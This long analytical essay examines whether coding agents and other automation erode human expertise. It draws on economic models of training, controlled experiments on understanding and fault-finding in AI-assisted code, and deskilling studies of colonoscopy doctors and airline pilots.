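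Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not estimate how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one. It persists when they exclude computer occupations, so it extends beyond programmers. Still, people whom no firm hires in their early twenties won't become senior reviewers ten years later unless they learn the work elsewhere.

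Whether firms will keep hiring juniors depends on how much a trained one is worth. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo) models a senior who teaches a novice in exchange for labour. The novice can't pay in advance or credibly promise to pay later (Kim, 2026, *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*). Novices can no longer exchange work that AI can do alone for training, but AI can also make a fully trained person more productive. In the model, training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI if a fully trained worker produces more than *e* (Euler's number, about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

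A simpler version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the apprentice earns nothing during training and afterwards produces *X* a year for herself, indefinitely. She can quit at any time and live on what she already knows. If the interest rate is *r* and she has *t* years of training left, she will stay only while her current output is at most *X* × *e*^(−*rt*). A senior who spreads the training over *T* years therefore collects, in today's money,

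*T* × *X* × *e*^(−*rT*),

which is greatest when *T* is 1/*r*. Putting that back into the limit on her output, the apprentice starts at *X*/*e*. The senior teaches her that much at the outset and sells her the rest for labour. If AI can do only work worth less than *X*/*e*, it takes nothing from the senior, because the apprentice never did that work.

In an invented example, a trained engineer produces $300,000 a year and a novice who barely beats AI produces $100,000. The ratio of their outputs is 3, and apprenticeship is safe. If AI improves and a novice must produce $150,000 to beat it, the ratio falls to 2. Training then becomes shorter and less profitable, and further improvements in AI could end it. But if the better AI also raises the trained engineer's output to $450,000, the ratio stays at 3.

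Firms could keep hiring juniors and still train them worse. In the model in Ide's (2025) *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, each person is a novice in one period and an expert in the next, and ends up as skilled as the expert she worked for. When machines take over some entry-level tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. Weaker experts hire the novices this frees up, so output rises at once. But more of the next generation then learns from weaker experts, and growth can slow without any fall in junior employment. Novices have no savings and their wages can't fall below zero, so they can't pay the best experts to take them on.

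Ide also shows how this can reverse. If automation saves the best experts enough supervision time to run more projects, they may take on more novices in total. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement. His model gives a software firm reason to look at who reviews the juniors' code as well as how many juniors it has.

Engineers also learn from people they never meet. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from repairing her own system, but if she writes up the cause, thousands of others can use it. This is an example from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and that the same effort produces both. AI supplies advice on the particular case, so people make less effort and add less to the general stock.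 If *X* is now that stock, next period's stock is

1 / (*Σ*² + 1 / (*X* + *G*)),

where *G* is the general knowledge that people's effort adds and *Σ*² measures how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. Take *Σ*² = 0.1, with *X* and *G* both equal to 5. The stock stays at 5. If AI leads people to make less effort and *G* falls to 2, the stock drops to about 4.1. With less general knowledge, effort brings less reward, so people cut back further.

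This decline can continue until no general knowledge remains, but only if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply when it benefits them less. In the model, effort *E* reduces a person's payoff by *E*^*α*/*α*, and if *α* is below 1.25, a community with very little knowledge left sees that knowledge fall towards zero. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) adds that where a profession has mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it.

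*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model's result depends on how strongly effort responds, which nobody has measured, and questions the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. That assumption seems the weakest for software, since an engineer can ask an AI system to explain why double refunds happen as well as to fix one. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that generates knowledge. If it is an imperfect substitute for human effort, their model still has a low-knowledge state, but some knowledge remains. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. A real engineering team has older members who can pass on what they know, at least until they retire.

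Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, deal most directly with review. They expect the cost of automating a task to fall with cheaper computing while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time and experience, so firms will be able to produce far more than they can afford to verify. In their model, the cost of checking is the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, divided by her expertise. Expertise changes over time according to

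growth in expertise = *b* × *T*^*γ* × (*P* + *σQ*)^(1−*γ*) − *m* × expertise,

where *T* is time in formal education, *P* is routine hands-on work, *Q* is simulated practice, *σ* is how realistic the simulation is, *b* is how readily people learn and *m* is how quickly expertise fades. The exponent *γ* sets how much theory matters compared with practice.

If *γ* is one half, there is no simulated practice, and agents take over three-quarters of the routine work, new expertise arrives half as fast. The stock of expertise eventually falls by half, and checking costs twice as much. If *γ* is 0.9, the same change reduces expertise by only about 13%. Catalini and colleagues think *γ* is well below 1 for many high-stakes tasks, but the size of the problem depends on how far below. They would also replace some of the lost practice with simulations, which AI could make cheap and personal.

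That equation does not include time spent checking AI output, so Catalini and colleagues in effect assume that reviewers learn nothing from reviewing. Many engineers would dispute that.

### The case from earlier tools

Programmers have given up lower-level skills before. A compiler translates code that people can read into instructions for the processor. Before compilers became common, programmers wrote something close to those instructions by hand. Most engineers today couldn't do this well, and this has done little harm to software. A few specialists kept the skill, and everyone else used the time to build larger systems.

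Calculators are another reassuring case. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). But those students were still attending mathematics lessons, so the result supports using a tool alongside teaching and practice more strongly than it supports giving up the practice.

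The comparison with compilers has a different weakness, which is that an agent has to make decisions a compiler doesn't. Programmers stopped reading a compiler's output because they seldom needed to. A programming language has exact rules, and a sound compiler follows them, so the code the programmer wrote still determines what the program does. But asking an agent to let customers cancel an order within thirty minutes leaves open what happens if the warehouse has already packed the box. The agent picks an answer, and someone has to check whether it is correct. As long as companies make engineers responsible for reading the agent's code, those engineers still need a skill that compilers allowed most programmers to drop. The comparison will be a good one if agents and automated checks become reliable enough that nobody has to read the code.

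Reviewing may also be a form of practice. An engineer who reads fifty agent-written changes a week sees more designs and more kinds of mistake than one who writes three changes herself. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that firms could rebuild junior jobs around correcting AI, so that new workers develop judgement on its output instead of on routine tasks. Whether they would learn enough probably depends on feedback, which Bainbridge thought essential to this kind of knowledge. A junior who explains why a change is wrong learns from seeing a test confirm it, but if she approves a change that refunds a customer twice and never hears about the error, she may only grow more confident.

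Automation can also make the remaining work more skilled. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that wages rise when automation removes an occupation's simpler tasks, because the remaining expertise becomes more valuable, and tend to fall when it removes the hardest tasks, because more people can do what is left. If agents take over routine coding and leave engineers the design, testing and difficult faults, engineers will have good reason to stay skilled. But they will also need time, and an employer that doubles the output target because coding is faster uses up the hours that were supposed to go into design.

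The worry about experienced engineers is justified only if companies need human reviewers for longer than those engineers' skills last without practice, and if reviewing code is poor practice compared with writing it. Someone who learned to debug over fifteen years might keep enough of that ability to last through a short transition. The worry about juniors depends less on how fast skills fade, because juniors have yet to acquire them. The optimists are right about juniors only if people can learn to judge code without having written much of it, or if agents stop needing human judges before today's senior engineers retire.

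## Experiments on understanding and fault-finding after coding with AI

Researchers can test in an afternoon whether people understand AI-written code as well as code they write themselves. In three experiments with 35 to 54 participants each, people who had relied on AI understood less. Two smaller studies found no clear difference.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous programs start several jobs and deal with each one as it finishes, and faults like the double refund can easily arise in them.

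Shen and Tamkin randomly gave half of the participants a chat assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request. The other half had the same instructions and could search the web, but had no AI. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two short programs, one that ran a timer alongside other functions and one that fetched records and handled missing ones. Shen and Tamkin told both groups to work as fast as they could.

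Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, covering the ideas behind Trio, reading code, and debugging. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the work. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

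The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant, which used up much of the time the assistant saved them. Still, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, and nobody with AI did.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for the typical AI user. The group without AI also hit more errors that came from misunderstanding Trio, and Shen and Tamkin think that having to work out what was wrong taught these participants to debug. They had not planned the comparison by question type, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. If the difference between question types holds up, it matters for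 review, because someone can follow every line of the refund code and still not see how it fails.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though some of those subgroups were tiny. Even experienced participants seemed to learn less about a new tool when they used AI. But everyone was a beginner at Trio, so the experiment measured how people learn new skills and can't show what happens to skills they already have.

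### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| What the participant did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
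| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. However, the 86% comes from only two people. Participants also chose how they worked, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores, so any benefit probably came from thinking about the code.

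Handing all the work to the AI was the fastest approach, so an employer that rewards output gives engineers a reason to work this way, even though it was associated with a score of 39%.

### Looking for planted faults

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) asked 35 students, academics and professional developers to find faults, which is closer to code review than a quiz about a library is. Each participant received three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They solved one task by hand and one with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third.

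The researchers then planted faults, such as a reversed condition or a plus swapped for a minus, in the two finished programs and in a ready-made solution to the remaining task. Participants had not known they would have to look for faults, so they had no special reason to study the code while producing it.

| | Code they wrote | Code they generated | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
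| Estimated time per fault found | 33 seconds | 42 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Share of marked faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times in the table are estimates that adjust for the task, the order and the participants' backgrounds. The raw averages were 37, 60 and 109 seconds. The size of the difference between written and generated code is uncertain, as the data are consistent with hand-writing cutting the time per fault by anything from about 1% to 38%. The advantage of generated code over unseen code is much clearer, so people who prompt an assistant and fit its answers into a program learn something about the resulting code.

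Memory explains part of the pattern. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own programs, compared with 34% in generated ones. The researchers added the faults after both programs had passed their tests, so a participant could notice that a line had changed. A real fault is usually there from the start, so there is no correct version to remember. An author who misunderstood the request may also read her own mistake as correct. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well authors catch faults in their own work.

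A colleague who reviews an agent's pull request is in much the same position as the participants with unseen code, since she has a description and a program that she neither wrote nor prompted. The engineer who gave the agent its task knows more than this colleague, but perhaps less than the participants who used the chat assistant. Those participants had to judge the assistant's answers and fit them into the program, which an agent does by itself.

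Agents change how well the author knows the code; the colleague reviewing it had never seen it even when people wrote it by hand. If the author and a colleague check a change independently, and each finds faults at the rate measured in the experiment, together they miss about 3.8% of faults in code the author wrote (11.5% × 33.1%) and 6.6% in code she generated with a chat assistant (20% × 33.1%). If she passes the code along unread, the colleague alone misses 33%. The two lower figures are probably too low, because people tend to overlook the same difficult faults. Even so, in this example, skipping the author's check increases missed faults far more than her weaker understanding of generated code does.

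Participants who rated their coding ability one point higher on a five-point scale took about 37% less time per fault, while having written the code rather than generated it reduced the time by about 22%. More years of professional experience, however, went with slightly slower fault-finding. The researchers could not assign ability at random, so these comparisons are less reliable than those between written and generated code.

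### Whether people notice the difference

Before searching for faults, 33 participants rated how well they understood the two programs they had produced. Eighteen gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and three rated the generated code higher. The ratings were informative, since each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. But 24 people gave their own code the top mark and 17 gave it to the generated code, so many could not show a difference on the scale. An employer that asks engineers whether they understand their AI-written code could easily miss a modest loss of understanding.

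Participants also didn't make up for weaker understanding with more testing. Oertel and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the screen recordings between how people had checked the two programs. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

That trade-off might be sensible for programs this small. The assistant cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to about 14 and a half, while the later search for faults took only 30 seconds longer. The larger drawback is that people missed more faults, and how much those matter depends on what the code does. Three participants thought the difference in understanding was small here but would grow with the size of the task.

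### Coding with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files directly. The other used a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt most of the code themselves.

Balepur and colleagues did not include a group without AI because people in such groups often use it anyway. Shen and Tamkin had this problem in their first two pilot studies, where 35% and about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the later studies, they switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

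The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. They then answered questions about their own code, mostly without being able to look at it. When Balepur and colleagues showed them two snippets that did the same thing, one from their own program, they identified their own 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot group and 50% for guessing. They could state the purpose of a piece of their code 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the chatbot group.

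The groups scored almost the same, at 74% and 75%, on questions about what would happen to the website if a particular line changed. Answering these is closer to a reviewer's work than recognising a snippet is. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the site behaved without knowing its code. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agent users don't know what is in their code than that they can't reason about it.

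Next, both groups had 20 minutes to add features to their game using only the restricted chatbot, and they did about equally well. In the researchers' analysis, starting from better code helped the agent users about as much as understanding it less hurt them. Cognitive debt could likewise build up unnoticed in a company as long as the agent writes good code.

The study also suggests that reading an agent's edits helped students understand their code, but not as much as writing it. The seven students who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who let changes through by moving on to their next request averaged 62%. The careful students also tended to have stronger backgrounds, so their care may not explain the whole gap. Even they averaged less than the chatbot group.

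Prior knowledge of web programming made little difference to how well students using agents completed the first task, but it predicted how well they understood the result. A manager who judged these students by their finished websites would have had trouble identifying the stronger ones.

### Studies that found no clear difference

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to an existing sports application of about 3,800 lines. Each student worked first without GitHub Copilot, then with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 52% on questions about the application after working without Copilot and 48% after working with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

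With only 15 people, the study could miss a moderate loss of understanding. The order was also fixed, so the students had already spent half an hour in the same application before they used Copilot. That familiarity should have raised both their speed and their scores, but their scores did not rise. Copilot may have cancelled out a gain from familiarity, or there may have been no such gain.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the students who understood the application best with those who understood it least. When using Copilot, the stronger group switched from writing code back to looking at it 4.7 times as often as the weaker group. The weaker group spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's responses, while the stronger group spent 8%. One student passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions, and described the work as copying and pasting Copilot's first solution. Going back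 to the code may improve understanding, or people who already understand code may go back to it more often.

Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied 21 participants in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* and also found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, according to Oertel and colleagues. But participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled with questions about the code and with later tasks.

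The kind of code may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Qiao and colleagues asked about an application someone else had written. Each feature took only 70 to 80 lines, and writing those by hand may teach a person little about the other 3,700 lines. Oertel and Balepur asked people about code they had just produced, which is where writing by hand should help most. If so, writing one change by hand does little for an engineer's understanding of a large codebase. Engineers would build that understanding over months of changes, which studies this short cannot reproduce.

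*Echoes of AI* (2025), a trial whose participants included professional developers, studied the effect of AI assistants on how easy code is to maintain later. This is mainly a question about the code, since a program can be easy to change even if the engineer who submitted it couldn't explain it.

### Giving up sooner

Reviewers need persistence as well as understanding, because many faults show up only after a change has started to look fine. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied persistence in arithmetic and reading, not programming. In their first experiment, adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and some without. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved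 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the others.

In this experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a flawed test because weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions therefore removed many more people from the group without AI and probably left that group stronger. A second experiment with 585 people used a pretest without AI instead. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people scored lower and skipped more after using AI.

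In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, 11 percentage points below their pretest score. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. As in Shen and Tamkin's study, people chose for themselves how to use the tool, so an earlier randomised experiment in high-school mathematics, which Liu and colleagues cite, is better evidence that the type of help matters. Practising with GPT-4 hurt students' later unaided work, and a version designed to act as a tutor reduced the harm.

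These results probably don't show skill atrophy, because ten minutes with an assistant is unlikely to erase fraction skills that most adults learned in childhood. The people without AI were also in better practice, since they had just solved a dozen problems by themselves. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make people expect tasks to take less time, so working alone feels harder. They tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. Nobody in these experiments reviewed code, but if the effect does last, an engineer who has spent the morning directing an agent might give up sooner on a difficult review in the afternoon.

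### What short experiments leave open

Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Shen and Tamkin's last pilot study, with 20 people, found a gap in quiz scores of 1.7 standard deviations. Their main study, with 52 people and slightly easier conditions, found a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. A larger study might find an even smaller gap.

These studies tested people within minutes or hours of the work, so they can't show whether understanding more often improves or declines over time. An engineer who barely understands a feature when she merges it may learn it thoroughly over the next three months of repairs. Or she may have an agent do the repairs too, and know less about the system with every change.

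The AI systems are also well behind those that companies now require. Oertel and colleagues ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, on their own equipment. In ten trials beforehand, it never completed the grading task on the first attempt, so participants often had to step in. Balepur's agent used GPT-4.1. A current agent would probably complete tasks this small without help and leave people with even less to do. For that reason, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model might write code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to understand. It would also leave fewer faults to find.

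The participants had little reason to study the library closely, because they would not need it after the session and the researchers had told them to hurry. Engineers who will have to repair a system have a better reason to learn it, although employers with high output targets also tell them to hurry.

These experiments also tested only part of what a reviewer does. The faults that Oertel and colleagues planted were small alterations inside a single function. Reviewers of real changes also have to notice omissions, such as the missing message to the warehouse, which requires knowing the system. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. How well developers understood AI-assisted code depended on whether they had written it or whether it followed their team's conventions, not on seniority.

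None of these studies measures the atrophy of an established professional skill. Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new, while Oertel, Balepur and Qiao studied understanding of particular programs. Researchers could test for atrophy by measuring how many planted faults experienced engineers find in unfamiliar code. They could then randomly assign some engineers to keep writing code by hand and the rest to work only through agents, and test everyone again a year later.

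Such a trial would need more people than any of the programming experiments above. Suppose individual engineers' catch rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 10)² ≈ 63

engineers in each group. Shen and Tamkin had 26. The engineers in the hand-coding group would also have to avoid AI for a year, when many people in the pilot studies didn't manage it for an hour, and their employers would have to exempt them from any mandate. The closest thing to such a test so far is an observational study of doctors who had been using AI during colonoscopies.

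## Skill loss and its remedies in medicine, aviation and airport security

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the colon, inspects the lining and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspected polyps on the screen while the doctor looks. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer.

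*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that installed an AI tool at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the tool on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations with the tool in place. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

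The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. If the whole drop was due to the doctors' performance, they were missing adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. The data are consistent with a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

### Weaker doctors or different patients

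A detection rate is not a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients had adenomas. If *p* is the share of patients who have at least one and *c* is the chance that the doctor finds one in such a patient, then

detection rate = *p* × *c*.

Suppose the doctors at first found an adenoma in 70% of the patients who had one. A detection rate of 28.4% would then mean that about 41% of patients had one. The later rate of 22.4% could mean that the doctors were finding adenomas in only 55% of the patients who had them. It could also mean that they still found them in 70%, but only 32% of the later patients had adenomas.

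The mix of patients changed between the study's two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were examined. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, so they could not check whether doctors had started to hurry.

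The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, which would have lifted a rate of 28.4% to about 34%. Either a change in patients or doctors inspecting the colon less carefully on all days would explain why detection was low both with and without AI.

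Lack of practice is a poor explanation. The doctors did only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first, and did another 734 with AI. Budzyń and colleagues discount other trends over time because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, but the same reasoning counts against skill atrophy. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused, and feel less responsible, when it is off. This is closer to automation complacency than to a lost skill. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on.

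In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a response to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that some of this change may be harmless. A doctor who leaves the spotting to AI can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the colon and deciding which growths matter. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule AI-free periods so that doctors keep their unaided skill. But the Polish doctors already did almost half of their examinations without AI, and if AI did cause the drop, this unaided practice did not prevent it.

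In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov suggested that the study may have missed part of the harm, because the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, a kind of growth that is harder to see. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that the effect could be larger for these lesions, but they described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

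### Follow-up studies in Japan and Norway

Two longer studies found no such decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the study kept up a higher rate in their unaided examinations. Those who started below 25% showed no clear change. The doctors may have improved for other reasons. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it is unclear whether they would have improved more without it.

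The Japanese results also prompted a dispute about what doctors find when they use AI. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI but only 16 in the equally large group with it, and suggested that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team responded in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and that the gap more likely came from differences between the patients in the two groups than from doctors overlooking growths of that size. They added that existing studies differ too much to settle whether AI weakens unaided skill.

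The most direct follow-up is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. In the Norwegian study, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to identify the polyp.

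| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed from its starting rate by more than chance could explain. Of the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. Given the statistical uncertainty, that group's final rate could be anywhere between about 23% and 31%, so a modest loss is still possible, but one as large as the Polish drop looks unlikely.

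Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If AI mainly changes habits, the effect may fade once doctors stop using it. The Norwegian study averaged results over months, so it may have missed a brief dip. Its experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on the tool enough to lose skill.

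The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but did not clearly keep the gain. They were also learning throughout, since an average of about 17 months passed between their first and final examinations. Some did very few examinations in the last phase, so a small lasting gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians in a US survey worried they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of such a loss only in the Polish study.

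A lost skill may also stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. His example resembles the case of compilers, but for years those surgeons lacked a skill that their patients might still have needed.

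### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. An autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows the pilot which movements to make, and a flight management computer keeps track of the route. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) took these systems away from 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

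The pilots still controlled the aircraft well by hand, though only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic flying aids off. On arrival at the airport, with both the autopilot and flight director off, they left the assigned course in one of 48 cases and missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five. Casner and colleagues called their hand-flying a little rusty.

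The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight in their heads. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". None of the pilots practised navigating by radio beacons without the computer, although all had learned to do it early in their training. They could still operate the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

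The pilots were also weak at diagnosing failures. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. Pilots almost always said aloud that something was wrong, but often did not follow it up. When one altimeter gave false readings, only 11 of the 16 checked the others, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning went off, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times.

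Nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. But its results match those of a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned hand-eye skills but had become worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

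Code review depends on thinking skills. Shen and Tamkin also found their largest gap on debugging questions, though their participants were learning a new tool.

Casner and colleagues also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the computer handled the navigation, compared with 5% when they did it themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Following the computer's work closely may preserve the skill, or less able pilots may also tend to be less attentive. If the first explanation is right, engineers can get useful practice from supervising an agent, provided they follow what it is doing instead of waiting for the result.

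Other researchers have found more damage to physical control. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a manual landing approach. Recent practice predicted fine control better than total flying experience or time since flight school. They concluded that automation erodes this skill, especially among long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month. Both findings can be true if pilots lose precision long before they make the large errors that Casner counted. Years of experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice, which is the more troubling point for software firms.

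Pilots may not notice their skills declining. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which airline pilots believed they had kept strong instrument-flying skills, but flew every test manoeuvre below the standard for a US airline licence.

### Rules and guidance for pilots

Aviation regulators limit how long a pilot can go without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules let a pilot make a private flight in good visibility, without passengers, after almost two years of inactivity. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more of the thinking skills that fade fastest. These limits do little to prevent skill loss from automation, however. The 747 pilots averaged 623 hours in the air during the previous year, yet none of them practised navigating without the computer.

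Airline pilots also have to show regularly that they can handle particular emergencies. *Pilot Handling Skills* gives the examples of taking off safely after losing an engine and abandoning a landing with one engine out. Simulators let pilots rehearse such events without endangering anyone. But practice may not help with an unfamiliar problem. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training did no better on any of the three failures than those who had not. The researchers suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for others.

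The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also pressed airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. It issued alerts about manual flying in 2013 and 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. *Flightpath Management* (2022), a longer FAA circular, covers manual flying, managing automation, and monitoring the aircraft. The circular is guidance, so airlines do not have to follow it.

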